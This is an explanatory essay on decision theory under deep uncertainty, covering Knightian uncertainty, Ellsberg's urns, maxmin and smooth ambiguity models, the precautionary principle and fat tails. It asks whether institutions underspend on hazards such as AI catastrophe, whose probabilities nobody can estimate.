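# Do institutions neglect risks whose probabilities cannot be estimated?

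## What it means for a probability to be unknown, and what neglect would be

Governments, insurers and companies commonly decide how much to spend against a hazard by considering how likely it is and how much harm it would do. For some hazards, nobody can estimate the likelihood, or at least not in a way that others accept. Whether institutions then spend too little is a question for economics, philosophy and the study of regulation, and the answer depends a good deal on what "unknown" and "neglect" mean.

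A catastrophe caused by artificial intelligence is one such hazard. In 2022 the US Congress required the Secretary of Homeland Security to report on threats to human civilization and to estimate the likelihood and consequences of each separately "where reasonably feasible and credible". The department and the Federal Emergency Management Agency asked RAND, a policy research organization, to assess the threats. In *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment*, Willis, Narayanan and colleagues (2024) estimated that a volcanic supereruption occurs about once every 15,000 years and that an asteroid three kilometers across hits the Earth about once every 10 million years. They gave no figure for AI. They called its likelihood "deeply uncertain" because the hazard is entirely new and little rigorous modeling of it exists. They also doubted that asking experts for numbers in a structured way would help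 much, because they would have low confidence in an estimate from any source for hazards this new or this poorly understood for the foreseeable future.

### Risk, ambiguity and deep uncertainty

The idea that some probabilities have no numerical value goes back to two books published in 1921. In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, the economist Frank Knight (1921) used "risk" only for cases in which people know how outcomes are distributed across a group of similar instances, either by calculation, as with dice, or from statistics. He called everything else "uncertainty", which he said usually arises because a situation is so nearly unique that it belongs to no group of similar instances.

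Groups of cases mattered to Knight because they make losses more predictable. A firm that insures ten thousand houses can turn the chance of fire into a fairly steady annual cost, which nobody can do with a one-off event. But Knight conceded that for someone who faces a single case in isolation, it makes no practical difference whether the uncertainty is measurable, because the person forms an opinion of the odds and acts on it as on any other odds. A catastrophe that can happen only once is about as isolated as a case can be. Taken at face value, then, the concession implies that the lack of a measurable probability should not change how an institution treats the hazard.

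John Maynard Keynes went further in *A Treatise on Probability* (1921) and denied that every probability is a number. He considered the obvious counterexample, the insurers at Lloyd's of London, who would quote a price on almost anything. Before the US presidential election of 1912, they charged 60 percent of the sum insured for cover against a win by Woodrow Wilson, 30 percent for William Taft and 20 percent for Theodore Roosevelt. These rates add up to 110 percent, and only one of the three could win, so anyone who sold equal cover on all three was sure of a 10 percent profit. Keynes concluded that these were a bookmaker's prices and not evidence of reasoned probabilities. He also thought that people cannot even rank some probabilities. If the barometer is high but the clouds are black, there may be no answer to whether rain is more likely than not, and a walker may as well decide on a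 whim whether to take an umbrella.

Keynes also objected to the phrase "unknown probability" when it suggests that a true figure exists and we merely lack the evidence to find it. For Keynes, a probability relates a conclusion to the evidence somebody actually has, so new evidence produces a new probability rather than revealing the old one. People still use the phrase in the sense he rejected. Willis and colleagues, for example, write that experts can posit how likely a nuclear war is but that its true probability is not knowable. On Keynes's view, there is no such quantity to know until someone specifies the evidence. Later, in *The General Theory of Employment* (1937), he gave the prospect of a European war and the price of copper twenty years ahead as examples of uncertain matters, and wrote, "We simply do not know." He added that people must act anyway, and that they behave as if they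 had a proper calculation behind them.

Later writers have divided Knight's "uncertainty" into *ambiguity* and *deep uncertainty*. Economists speak of ambiguity when people know what might happen but not how probable each outcome is, or know the probability only as a range. Lawyers tend to keep Knight's name for it. *We simply do not know* (Sunstein 2024), for example, defines "Knightian uncertainty" this way. Deep uncertainty is more severe, because experts do not agree on the model, the probabilities or even the list of possible outcomes. AI belongs in this class, judging by RAND's work, since Willis and colleagues listed no measures for response and recovery after an AI catastrophe because they considered its pathways and outcomes too uncertain. *Risk*, in the strict sense, means that people know the probabilities or can estimate them well, although in ordinary speech the word covers any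 hazard.

### Ellsberg's two urns

For forty years economists doubted that Knight's distinction affected behavior, since people without statistics might simply guess a probability and act on it. Daniel Ellsberg, then an analyst at RAND, proposed a test in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (1961). He asked the reader to imagine two urns, each holding 100 balls. The first holds red and black balls in an undisclosed proportion, so anywhere from 0 to 100 of them may be red. In the second, the reader has counted 50 red and 50 black. A correct bet on the color of a ball drawn at random pays $100, and a wrong one pays nothing.

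Most people Ellsberg asked did not care which color they bet on when both bets were on the same urn. But when he fixed the color and let them choose the urn, they preferred the urn whose balls had been counted, whether the bet was on red or black.

No single probability fits that pair of answers. Let *p* be the probability that such a person gives to drawing red from the uncounted urn, so that black has probability 1 − *p*. The counted urn offers each color with probability 1/2. Preferring it for red means that *p* is less than 1/2, and preferring it for black means that 1 − *p* is less than 1/2, so *p* would have to be both less than and greater than 1/2. Risk aversion cannot explain the answers, because all four bets have the same two payoffs and differ only in the chance of winning.

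Economists call this preference for known odds *ambiguity aversion*. A little evidence does not remove it. Ellsberg found that people who imagined having already drawn one red and one black ball from the uncounted urn would pay somewhat more to bet on it, but still much less than they would pay to bet on the other urn. His explanation was that, besides the prize and the odds, people consider how much information they have about the odds, how reliable it is, and whether the sources agree.

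This was weak evidence about human behavior. Ellsberg put hypothetical questions to colleagues, many of them eminent theorists, without running a controlled experiment, and he reported that some never made the choice. The example was forceful because others stood by the choice after they had seen the contradiction, including, for a time, L. J. Savage, the statistician whose axioms of rational choice it violates.

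### The Bayesian reply

Savage's axioms belong to a tradition, now called Bayesian, in which a probability is a degree of belief and need not rest on past frequencies. The philosopher Frank Ramsey had proposed in the 1920s to measure such beliefs by what people will bet on them. Someone just willing to bet on an event at odds of 2 to 1 gives it a probability of 1/3. People can consider bets on any event, even one that has never happened, so an observer can always infer a *subjective probability* from a person's bets if they are consistent with one another. On this view, every hazard has a subjective probability.

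Bayesians think people who insist on the counted urn are making a mistake, and Ellsberg's second example shows what the mistake would be. An urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in an unknown mix. Offered $100 on red or $100 on black, people very often take red. Now suppose a yellow ball also pays $100, whichever bet they choose. Many of the same people switch to black, because "black or yellow" covers 60 balls for certain, while "red or yellow" might cover as few as 30. The change added the same payoff to both bets, so the switch violates Savage's sure-thing principle. The principle is hard to reject when stated plainly: if two options pay the same when some event occurs, that event should play no part in the choice between them.

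A coin toss further weakens the case for preferring the counted urn. Ellsberg noted that people who may pick their own color, as in some experiments that the decision theorist Howard Raiffa ran with students, can toss a coin to decide. If they bet on red after heads and on black after tails, their chance of winning from the uncounted urn is ½*p* + ½(1 − *p*), where *p* is the proportion of red balls. This equals one half whatever the mix, so the ambiguity is gone. The argument is good for urns but much weaker for hazards, because an agency cannot use a coin toss to decide whether it will benefit from a pandemic or from the absence of one.

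Whether ambiguity aversion is irrational remains in dispute. Even if the Bayesians are right that it is, some probabilities would still feel less certain than others. Ellsberg quotes Savage's own admission that people feel "sure" of some probabilities and "unsure" of others, and that he knew of no way to make the difference precise. Jon Elster, a political theorist whom Sunstein cites, gave an example of the unsure kind. He said one could get a political scientist to state the probability that Norway will be a democracy in the year 3000, but asked whether anyone would contemplate acting on the figure.

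Berger and Bosetti report in *Are Policymakers Ambiguity Averse?* that theorists of rational choice call a choice objectively rational if the person who makes it can convince others that it is right, and subjectively rational if others cannot convince that person that it is wrong. Probability estimates can be divided in much the same way. A geologist can defend an estimated rate of supereruptions to a skeptic by pointing to deposits in the ground. A forecaster who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 5 percent may have coherent beliefs that nobody can refute, but a budget committee that prefers 0.1 percent has made no demonstrable error either. Bayesians are therefore right that somebody can always state a probability, but a probability that "cannot be estimated" is one that nobody can estimate in a way others must accept. This matters more to public institutions than to individuals, because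 institutions have to justify their spending to people who start from other beliefs.

Such numbers go missing for three common reasons:

- **There is no record of past events.** AI is the plain case. A thin record can be enough, as the supereruption figure shows, though Willis and colleagues warn that the geological record is incomplete.
- **An adversary adapts.** A government that judges an attack on a port unlikely, and guards the port lightly, has just made the port a better target. Past attacks reveal what paid against past defenses. Nuclear war has some of this character too, since the decisions of a few leaders can change the danger quickly.
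- **Experts conflict.** Published estimates that a nuclear war will occur this century run, by RAND's account, from negligible to more than 80 percent. More data need not help if the experts disagree about what the data mean, and Ellsberg expected ambiguity to be high in such cases even where information is plentiful.

### Neglect and overreaction

Suppose two hazards would each do $10 billion of damage, and the same sort of program would work equally well against either. Long records show that the first has a one in a hundred chance of happening each year. The second has never happened. Specialists' estimates of its annual probability range from one in a thousand to one in twenty, and the best single estimate anyone can make from them is also one in a hundred. An institution *neglects* the second hazard if it spends less on it than on the first, and *overreacts* to it if it spends more.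 As in Ellsberg's choice, the stakes and the best estimate are the same for both options but only one of the probabilities is known, though here the stakes are a loss instead of a prize.

Both words are necessary because a dislike of unknown odds can lead officials to do either less or more about a hazard. An official who distrusts a rough estimate may leave the hazard out of the budget or spend extra to eliminate it. Berger and Bosetti cite work in which ambiguity aversion justifies stricter climate policy.

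This comparison is hard to make in practice. The two hazards must be alike in what spending can achieve as well as in the size of the loss. Willis and colleagues know of no credible way to prevent a supereruption, so we can't infer anything about attitudes to probability from a small budget for preventing one, and that budget would be a poor yardstick for spending on AI or pandemics. The best estimate of a probability may also be very loose. In that case, we can be confident that an institution neglects the risk only if it spends less than it would on a similar hazard whose probability is known to be at the bottom of the credible range. For nuclear war, the bottom of that range is "negligible", so almost no budget would be small enough to establish neglect.

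A different complaint is that an institution spends too little, or too much, for the good it does. That is a matter for cost-benefit analysis, which Sunstein (2015), in *Financial Regulation and Cost-Benefit Analysis*, describes as an effort to quantify the consequences of a measure and, as far as is feasible, to monetize them, meaning to express them in money. The benefits should then justify the costs. Nothing in this test refers to a second hazard. (It does need probabilities, and when they are missing Sunstein would have agencies ask how large the benefits must be to cover the cost.)

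Either complaint can be true without the other. At one chance in a hundred, each hazard in the example costs $100 million a year on average. Leaving aside any special dislike of large losses, a program that removes one of them entirely is worth buying at $60 million a year but not at $150 million. An agency that refuses both programs at $60 million fails the cost-benefit test twice, but it treats the recorded and unrecorded hazards alike, so it neglects neither in the comparative sense. It may have a short horizon or a thin budget, and a better probability estimate would fix neither. If each program instead costs $150 million a year and the agency buys protection only against the recorded hazard, it neglects the unrecorded one by comparison. Yet on cost-benefit grounds it was right to refuse protection against the unrecorded hazard and should have refused the other program as well.

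## How much to spend when no probability is agreed

Anyone who accuses an institution of neglecting a hazard needs some idea of what it should have spent. Suppose a hazard would do $10 billion of damage, and experts put its annual probability anywhere between 0.1 percent and 2 percent. A program costing $40 million a year would halve that probability. Whether the program is worth funding depends on how the institution handles the experts' disagreement, and economists and philosophers have proposed several rules for doing so.

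### The break-even probability

Let *p* be the annual probability without the program. Halving it prevents an average loss of ½ × *p* × $10 billion a year, which equals the program's cost when *p* is 0.8 percent. This is the *break-even probability*, and the program pays for itself if *p* is higher. This calculation assumes that a 1 percent chance of losing $10 billion is no worse than a certain loss of $100 million. That is reasonable for a large national government but not for a company that the loss would bankrupt.

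Nobody has to know *p* to use this test, which is why US regulators turn to it when they cannot quantify a benefit. They need to know only which side of the line *p* falls on. If the program cost $4 million, the break-even probability would be 0.08 percent and every expert's figure would justify buying it. At $120 million it would be 2.4 percent and none would. At $40 million the line runs through the middle of the experts' range, and different ways of handling the disagreement give different answers:

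| Treatment of the disagreement | Annual probability used | Average saving per year | Verdict at $40 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean of the two extremes | 1.05% | $52.5 million | Fund |
| Geometric mean of the two extremes | 0.45% | about $22 million | Do not fund |
| Plan for the highest estimate | 2% | $100 million | Fund |
| Count the unknown as zero | 0% | nothing | Do not fund |
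| Act only if all the experts agree | 0.1% to 2% | $5 million to $100 million | No verdict |

Counting the unknown as zero is the hardest of these to defend, because no expert in the example believes it is zero and even the lowest estimate makes the program worth $5 million a year. But an analyst who adds up the benefits and leaves this one blank has in effect counted it as zero.

### Averaging the experts

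A Bayesian chooses the action *f* with the highest expected utility:

V(f) = Σ p(s) u(f(s))

Here *s* is a possible state of the world, p(s) is its subjective probability, and *u* measures how good the outcome is. When experts disagree, a Bayesian can weight each estimate by the chance that it is right. Equal weights on estimates of 0.1 percent and 2 percent give the arithmetic mean, 1.05 percent.

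The geometric mean is the square root of the product of the two estimates. It is midway between them in ratio terms, since 0.45 percent is about four and a half times the lower estimate and the higher estimate is about four and a half times 0.45 percent. This has some appeal when estimates differ by factors of ten or more, because the low ones barely affect an arithmetic mean. If the optimist says one in a million instead of one in a thousand, the arithmetic mean falls only from 1.05 to 1.00 percent, while the geometric mean falls to 0.014 percent. But this sensitivity also lets a single very confident optimist defeat the case for any program, and an estimate of zero makes the geometric mean zero regardless of the other estimates.

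The arithmetic mean is the better default for spending decisions. If there is an even chance that the pessimist is right, there is an even chance that the program saves $100 million a year, and that sum is the same however confident the optimist is. The case for the geometric mean is stronger when the experts' estimates are all noisy readings of the same evidence. Either way, the dispute depends on how much credence the pessimist deserves. The program is worth its cost if the weight on the pessimist's 2 percent estimate exceeds about 37 percent.

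Bayesian theory does not supply that weight. In *Ambiguity and the Bayesian Paradigm*, Gilboa and Marinacci (2011) entered the details of a 70-year-old smoker into five online calculators of heart-disease risk and got ten-year probabilities from 25 to 53 percent, so estimates can differ widely even for a common disease. They point out that Savage's axioms may persuade someone to adopt a probability without indicating which one, and they ask whether it is so rational to base important decisions on an arbitrary choice.

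This is a fair objection to false confidence, but an institution that refuses to pick a figure still either buys the program or does not. The economist Truman Bewley proposed preferring one action to another only if it does better under every probability in the set. In the example the experts' figures conflict, so this rule doesn't favor either choice. Gilboa and Marinacci note that one can complete the rule by keeping the status quo until an alternative does better under every probability. They think this may describe organizations rather well, though many theorists consider it less than rational. An agency that followed the completed rule would neither start the $40 million program nor cancel it if a predecessor had started it.

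The arithmetic mean of the experts' estimates can serve as a benchmark for neglect, and their range shows how far to trust it. An agency looks neglectful if it pays $40 million to halve a well-documented 1.05 percent hazard but refuses to pay the same when experts disagree and their estimates average 1.05 percent. It can defend the refusal by giving reasons to believe the optimist. That defense fails if the price is $4 million, because even the optimist's estimate would justify spending that much.

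### Planning for the worst estimate

Gilboa and Schmeidler (1989), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with Non-Unique Prior*, gave a foundation to a more cautious rule. The decision maker considers a set *C* of probability distributions, works out the expected utility of each action under all of them, and judges the action by the lowest result:

V(f) = min over P in C of E_P[u(f)]

In the example, the lowest result comes from the 2 percent estimate. At that estimate, the expected loss is $200 million a year without the program, compared with $100 million plus the $40 million cost with it. An institution following the rule would therefore fund the program, and would do so at any price up to $100 million.

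Maxmin is attractive partly because it needs no weights on the experts. It also explains why people avoid betting on Ellsberg's uncounted urn. Someone who thinks the urn might hold few red balls or few black ones will judge a bet on either color by the worse possibility. But the result depends heavily on which experts are included. If one more expert puts the probability at 10 percent, the most an institution could spend on the same program under the rule rises from $100 million to $500 million, even if nobody finds that expert credible.

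A softer version takes a weighted average of the worst and best cases. *On the effect of uncertainty on personal vaccination decisions* uses this rule to model people who doubt the published figures on a new vaccine or disease. Under this rule, the $40 million program should be funded if the weight on the worst case exceeds 37 percent. The Bayesian's threshold is the same, but the weight here expresses caution rather than a belief about who is right.

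### The smooth model

Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji (2002), in *A Smooth Model of Decision Making Under Ambiguity*, objected that maxmin mixes up what people know with how much they dislike not knowing. A large set *C* may reflect poor evidence or a cautious temperament, and the formula cannot separate them. Their own model does:

V(f) = Σ μ(π) φ( E_π[u(f)] )

Each π is one possible set of probabilities, such as one expert's view, and μ(π) is its weight. The function φ represents the person's attitude to ambiguity. If φ is a straight line, the model reduces to the Bayesian rule. If φ is concave (curves downward), the person is ambiguity averse, and bad scenarios count for more than their weight. If φ is extremely concave, the model approaches maxmin.

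If an agency gives the pessimist only a 20 percent weight, its average estimate is 0.48 percent. A Bayesian would refuse to pay $40 million for the resulting average saving of $24 million. But the program also narrows the gap between the two scenarios. Without it, the expected loss is $10 million if the optimist is right and $200 million if the pessimist is. With it, those totals become $45 million and $140 million, including the program's cost. Klibanoff and colleagues derive an exponential form of φ for people whose ambiguity aversion does not vary with how well off they are. With that form and moderate aversion (a coefficient of 0.01 per million dollars), the uncertain loss is as bad as a sure loss of $86 million without the program and $73 million with it, so the agency should fund the program. With half that coefficient, the figures are $65 million and $68 million, so the agency should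 not fund it.

This flexibility requires somebody to choose both the weights and the curvature. The idea that one expert has the right probability is also awkward for events that happen once. Klibanoff and colleagues infer the weights from bets on which probabilities are correct, but nobody could settle a bet on whether the true annual chance of a never-seen catastrophe was 0.1 or 2 percent. Denti and Pomatto (2022), in *Model and Predictive Uncertainty*, gave the smooth model a firmer axiomatic basis and studied the special case where the decision maker believes that data could reveal the true probabilities. That belief makes sense for car accidents or floods, but much less so for civilizational collapse.

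Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2008), in *The Subjective Approach to Ambiguity*, reject both maxmin and the smooth model as accounts of rational choice. Their example uses Ellsberg's three-color urn, but with black instead of red as the color known to make up one-third of the balls. A person can first pay to add a prize for yellow. If the ball turns out not to be yellow, the person bets on either black or red. Someone who has Ellsberg's preferences and sticks to the plan that looked best in advance will bet on red after buying the yellow prize and on black after declining it, even though the payment is gone by then and the remaining bets are the same. Al-Najjar and Weinstein think people would be embarrassed to see this, as they are when a fallacy is explained to them. They suspect that people are wary of the urns because wariness serves them well when an opponent can manipulate the odds. If so,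 extra caution makes sense against terrorists, who can change the odds, but not against volcanoes.

This criticism is a reason not to use ambiguity aversion to set public budgets. It matters less for describing how institutions behave, where the smooth model makes a surprising prediction about prevention.

### When ambiguity aversion lowers prevention

Alary, Gollier and Treich (2013) showed in *The Effect of Ambiguity Aversion on Insurance and Self-protection* that people who dislike unknown odds may spend less on prevention, though one might expect them to spend more on every kind of safety. The paper distinguishes *self-insurance*, spending that lowers the size of a loss, such as stockpiling medicine for an epidemic, from *self-protection*, spending that lowers the probability of a loss, such as enforcing a ban on risky experiments.

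A household has wealth *w* and may lose an amount *L* with an ambiguous probability. Because the household is risk averse, the value of an extra dollar after the loss, u′(w − L), is greater than its value before the loss, u′(w).

1. Ambiguity aversion acts like pessimism. The household is worse off in scenarios where the loss is likely, and the concave φ gives those scenarios extra weight. It therefore behaves as if the probability of loss were some figure *q* that is higher than its average estimate.
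2. Pessimism raises self-insurance. The most the household would pay for one more dollar after a loss is q·u′(w − L) / [q·u′(w − L) + (1 − q)·u′(w)], which rises with *q*.
3. Pessimism lowers self-protection. For a small cut in the probability, the household would pay at most [u(w) − u(w − L)] / [q·u′(w − L) + (1 − q)·u′(w)] per unit of probability. The top line is the benefit and does not depend on *q*, because going from 20 to 19 percent helps exactly as much as going from 10 to 9. The bottom line is what a dollar is worth to the household on average, and it rises with *q* because a household that expects to be poor finds every dollar harder to spare.

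The two effects can differ greatly in size. Suppose the household has $100,000, may lose half of it, and has logarithmic utility, a standard form under which each doubling of wealth is equally valuable. If ambiguity aversion raises *q* from 10 to 20 percent, the household would pay 33 cents instead of 18 for an extra dollar after a loss, but about $578 instead of $630 to cut the probability of loss by one percentage point. The fall in the amount paid for prevention would be negligible for a rich country's government facing a $10 billion loss, because such a loss barely changes what a dollar is worth to the country. It could matter for a catastrophe that destroyed much of the country's wealth.

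The pessimism of the first step also raises demand for ordinary insurance. Alary and colleagues show that ambiguity aversion makes people choose a lower deductible if they are unsure only about whether a loss will happen, not how large it will be.

The result for prevention depends on strong conditions. All the ambiguity must lie in the probability of a single bad state, and the household must pay for prevention in the same period that the loss may occur. Prevention must also cut the probability by the same number of percentage points in every scenario, or by less in the worse ones. If there are more than two possible outcomes, Alary and colleagues also assume that risk aversion declines with wealth and that the bad state is bad enough.

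The $40 million program does not meet the condition on effort. Because it halves the probability, it lowers the risk by one percentage point if the pessimist is right but by only a twentieth of a point if the optimist is. It therefore helps most in the scenario that most worries an ambiguity-averse person. The economist Arthur Snow showed in 2011 that ambiguity aversion raises self-protection in such cases, and Alary and colleagues accept his result as consistent with theirs.

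The timing of the spending also matters. *The Impact of Ambiguity Prudence on Insurance and Prevention* (Berger 2014) considers prevention that people pay for in an earlier period than the loss, as when someone exercises in youth to avoid a heart attack in old age. Because the person pays before any loss, pessimism about the later period no longer makes the money harder to spare. Berger found that if prevention cuts the probability of loss by the same amount in every scenario, ambiguity aversion leaves spending unchanged for people whose aversion is constant and raises it for those whose aversion fades as they become better off. If prevention cuts the probability by the same proportion in every scenario, both groups spend more. The effect is uncertain only if prevention makes the odds more ambiguous, which Berger considers implausible in most situations.

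Most public precautions resemble Berger's case more closely, since governments pay for levees, inspections and research years before any disaster. So ambiguity aversion alone gives little reason to expect institutions to neglect prevention, and any neglect probably has another cause. In Berger's equal-cut case, a measure removes 0.05 percentage points of risk whichever expert is right. It saves $5 million a year in the example under every expert's estimate, so an agency can decide on it without settling their dispute.

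### The precautionary principle

Many lawyers and environmental regulators prefer a principle to a formula. The Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at a United Nations conference in 1992, says that where there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures. Few economists would object. The principle rules out treating an unknown risk as zero, and the words "cost-effective" leave open how much to spend.

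Stronger versions of the precautionary principle put the burden of proof on whoever creates a potential risk and require regulation even if nobody can show that significant harm is likely. Sunstein (2003), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, argued that these versions give no guidance because, in the cases that matter, every option, including doing nothing, creates some risk and is therefore forbidden.

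Suppose the hazard in the $10 billion example is a pandemic, and the program collects animal viruses so that scientists can prepare vaccines. The laboratory might leak a virus, with equally bad results, and experts put the chance of that anywhere up to 1 percent a year. On the most pessimistic figures, the program now costs $100 million in remaining natural risk, $100 million in leak risk and $40 million in fees, against $200 million for doing nothing. A worst-case planner who backed the program before should now oppose it. That decision changes once the highest credible leak estimate passes 0.6 percent, so this estimate needs as much scrutiny as the original one.

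Critics often identify precaution with the *maximin* rule, which ignores probabilities and picks the action whose worst outcome is least bad. Despite the similar name, it differs sharply from Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule. Even without any risk of a leak, maximin rejects the $40 million program, because the worst possible loss is $10.04 billion with the program and $10 billion without it. Taken literally, maximin never justifies spending on prevention that does not eliminate the hazard. It favors shelters and stockpiles, or a complete ban. In *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, Sunstein grants that the rule can seem right when probabilities are unknown, and mentions artificial intelligence as a possible case. He sees serious problems with it if eliminating the worst case would be very costly or risky, would create uncertain risks of its own, or would sacrifice large benefits,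 including potential "miracles".

Defenders of precaution reply that they never meant it to cover every imaginable harm. Hopster, writing on climate policy, proposes a version for situations where cost-benefit analysis gives no answer, and notes that scholars on all sides confine precaution to realistic possibilities. This partly answers the charge of paralysis, since regulators may ignore a precaution's far-fetched side effects. But someone must decide which possibilities are realistic, and for a hazard that has never occurred, this is close to what the experts were already disputing. *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability* (Stewart, 2025) addresses a more basic challenge from the philosopher Martin Peterson, who argued that any suitably precise version of the precautionary principle is incoherent.

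### Fat tails

So far the loss has been fixed at $10 billion. For many catastrophes, the size of the loss is as uncertain as its probability, and this can matter more than the choice of average. Suppose a $10 billion disaster has a 1 percent chance each year, and worse disasters could cost $100 billion, $1 trillion and so on. If each is a hundredth as likely as the one before, the expected annual losses are $100 million, $10 million, $1 million and so on, which add up to about $111 million. If each is a tenth as likely, each adds another $100 million, so the total depends on where the analyst stops. Stopping at $100 trillion, close to a year's world output, gives $500 million. Statisticians say a distribution has a *fat tail* when probability falls this slowly as outcomes become more extreme.

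In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009), the economist Martin Weitzman argued that ignorance itself produces fat tails. If future consumption is e^(−Y), a larger *Y* means a deeper collapse. With the utility function economists generally use, the value of an extra unit of consumption is proportional to e^(ηY), where η measures risk aversion, so it grows exponentially with *Y*. If *Y* follows a normal distribution with a known spread, the probabilities shrink faster than this value grows, and the average value is finite. But analysts have to estimate the spread from limited data. Allowing for error in that estimate turns the normal distribution into Student's *t* distribution, whose tail shrinks only as a power of *Y*. That is too slow to offset the exponential growth, so the average value is infinite.

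Taken literally, this "dismal theorem" implies that people should give up nearly all they consume today to secure a little more in the worst futures. Weitzman did not recommend that, but concluded that analysts must assume some limit on how bad a catastrophe can be, for instance through the value they place on civilization's survival, and that the result of a cost-benefit analysis may depend mostly on that limit.

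William Nordhaus, who built one of the best-known economic models of climate change, replied in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* (2009). He agreed that the choice of distribution is important but argued that the theorem holds only if the tail is fat enough and utility falls without limit as consumption approaches zero. That assumption about utility implies that society would pay almost anything to avoid even a tiny chance of extinction. The same reasoning would apply to asteroids and any other hazard with a slight chance of ending humanity, and nobody could pay an unlimited sum for all of them.

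Nordhaus's objection rules out the infinity and the idea that fat tails justify any expense, but Weitzman's more modest point still holds. In the example with tenfold steps, an analyst who ignores disasters above $10 billion reports one fifth of the expected loss, and nothing in the historical record will reveal the mistake. An institution can therefore neglect a hazard by assuming too small a loss, even if it uses a reasonable probability.

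### Paying for information first

An institution can try to reduce the disagreement instead of choosing among the rules. How much that is worth depends on whether the new information would change its decision. Suppose a study could establish which expert is right, and the agency gives them equal weight. Without the study, the agency funds the program, which wastes $35 million a year if the true probability is 0.1 percent. The study has a 50 percent chance of preventing that waste, so it is worth $17.5 million for each year its answer remains useful. An agency that started from the geometric mean would have refused the program. It would value the study at about $11 million a year for the chance to correct a mistaken refusal, so people who disagree about the program can still agree on the research.

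Real studies are less conclusive. If the study picks the right expert 80 percent of the time, its value to the agency that weights the experts equally falls from $17.5 million to $8 million a year. If it is right only 60 percent of the time, it is worth nothing, because even after a reassuring result the agency would put the probability at 0.86 percent, just above break-even, and would still fund the program. Research on a hazard may therefore have no value for the decision at hand. This is a concern for AI, given RAND's doubts that structured expert surveys would yield a trustworthy figure.

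An ambiguity-averse agency might turn down a free study. In Al-Najjar and Weinstein's urn, a bet on "red or yellow" has a known two-thirds chance of winning. Someone holding that bet who learns that the ball is not yellow is left with a bet on red at unknown odds, and so may prefer not to be told. Al-Najjar and Weinstein count this against the whole theory of ambiguity aversion. Siniscalchi, in *Two out of three ain't bad*, answers that such results reflect trade-offs natural to people who care about ambiguity. A public body would find it hard to justify refusing free evidence on those grounds.

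With equal weights, the program is worth $12.5 million a year more than it costs, so waiting a year for a study loses that amount on average. The loss would be far larger if the disaster were irreversible. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, showed in 1974 that avoiding irreversible steps has extra value when more information is expected. *Prevention and Precaution* (Courbage, Peter and colleagues, 2025) builds this into its definition of precaution as a response to limited information that may become more complete over time. On this view, an agency that thinks the pessimist might be right can fund the program and the study together, then drop the program if the study is reassuring. This works better for inspections, which an agency can stop at the end of a budget year, than for a $10 billion seawall, whose cost can't be recovered once it is built.

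## How people and officials choose when probabilities are missing

Ellsberg's uncounted urn offers people a prize at roughly even odds, whereas a catastrophe brings a loss and is usually unlikely in any one year. Experimenters have since varied both the outcome and its likelihood, and in many of their experiments people dislike unknown odds less or come to prefer them.

### The fourfold pattern

Baillon and Bleichrodt (2015), in *Testing Ambiguity Models through the Measurement of Probabilities for Gains and Losses*, replaced the urns with movements in stock indices and studied losses as well as gains. Their results imply a "fourfold pattern" of attitudes:

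| | Likely | Unlikely |
|---|---|---|
| Gain | Avoid unknown odds | Prefer unknown odds |
| Loss | Prefer unknown odds | Avoid unknown odds |

Most catastrophes are unlikely losses. If the pattern holds for institutions, they would overreact to remote hazards of unknown probability rather than neglect them, spending more to eliminate such a hazard than one whose probability can be estimated from records.

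### Likelihood insensitivity

People tend to treat an unknown chance as closer to 50 percent than their best estimate of it. This tendency, which economists call *likelihood insensitivity*, can produce all four patterns in the table. If people treat a 10 percent chance as 24 percent, they will find an unlikely prize too attractive and an unlikely loss too frightening. If they treat a 90 percent chance as 71 percent, they will undervalue a likely prize and take a likely loss too lightly.

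Those figures are averages from a representative sample of nearly 3,000 Americans. Dimmock, Kouwenberg and colleagues (2015), in *Estimating ambiguity preferences and perceptions in multiple prior models*, asked each of them to choose between two boxes of 100 colored balls, one with its contents visible and one with its contents hidden. Drawing a ball of a winning color could earn them $15. After each choice, the odds on the visible box were raised if the respondent had preferred the hidden box and lowered if they had preferred the visible one, until they were close to indifferent between the two.

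| Winning colors | Chance if all colors are equally likely | Avoided the hidden box | Preferred the hidden box | Known chance that respondents found equally good, on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 10 | 10% | 19% | 60% | 24% |
| 1 of 2 | 50% | 52% | 38% | 48% |
| 9 of 10 | 90% | 58% | 30% | 71% |

About 81 percent of respondents were insensitive to likelihood, meaning they disliked the hidden box more when nine colors won than when one did.

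Dimmock and colleagues explain the answers with a weighted average of the worst and best cases. Let π be the neutral estimate, such as 10 percent for one color in ten. A respondent who is unsure of it considers every probability from (1 − δ)π to (1 − δ)π + δ, where δ measures the doubt. If the worst case has weight α, the hidden box is as good as a known chance of

m = (1 − δ)π + (1 − α)δ

For the sample as a whole, the best fit is δ = 0.40 and α = 0.56. With one winning color in ten, the range is 6 to 46 percent. It extends much further above 10 percent than below because 10 percent is much closer to 0 than to 100. The weighted average is about 24 percent, so people prefer the hidden box even though they give slightly more weight to the worst case than to the best.

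For a loss, the worst case is the top of the probability range, so α and 1 − α change places. The survey had one question about losses, a hypothetical $15 at even odds. Forty percent of respondents preferred the hidden box, 34 percent avoided it and 27 percent were indifferent. If their doubt was the same as for gains, their average answer implies an α of about 0.47. With those values, a loss would count as 19 percent likely whether the best estimate of its probability was 1 percent or 0.1 percent.

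The survey did not ask about such rare losses, so the 19 percent figure should not be taken literally. But people with a milder version of the habit would still spend too much on unlikely hazards, and would hardly care whether experts put the probability at one in a hundred or one in a thousand.

Careless answers could produce some of the same pattern, because random errors about a 10 percent chance have more room above it than below. Carelessness was common among the American respondents, 42 percent of whom contradicted an earlier choice on at least one of two check questions. In *The Distribution of Ambiguity Attitudes*, von Gaudecker, Wogrolly and Zimpelmann (2022) allowed for such errors when they analyzed six rounds of bets by almost 2,200 Dutch people, mostly on the stock market but in one round also on climate change. Most of these people still showed large insensitivity.

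### How common these attitudes are

People differ more than averages show. Von Gaudecker and colleagues sorted their subjects into four types, each making up 20 to 30 percent of the sample. One type behaved much as a Bayesian would. Two were very insensitive to likelihood, one disliking ambiguity and the other slightly liking it. The last type answered too erratically to classify. People who disliked ambiguity about the stock market generally disliked it about the climate as well, which suggests that this dislike is a lasting trait.

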